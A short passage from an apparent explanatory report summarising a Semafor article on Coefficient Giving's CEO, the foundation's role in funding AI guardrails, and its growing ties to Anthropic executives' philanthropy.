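Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger, defended its role in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calling the creation of guardrails for AI a "really natural role" for philanthropy because government moves more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. The same article describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and says it is likely to channel much of the money they plan to give away. That money would reduce the foundation's dependence on Moskovitz, as he has long wanted. It would also tie the foundation's grantees more closely to a company that the administration has barred from federal agencies,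 and make the Bull Moose Project's description of a single network more accurate than it was in 2026.
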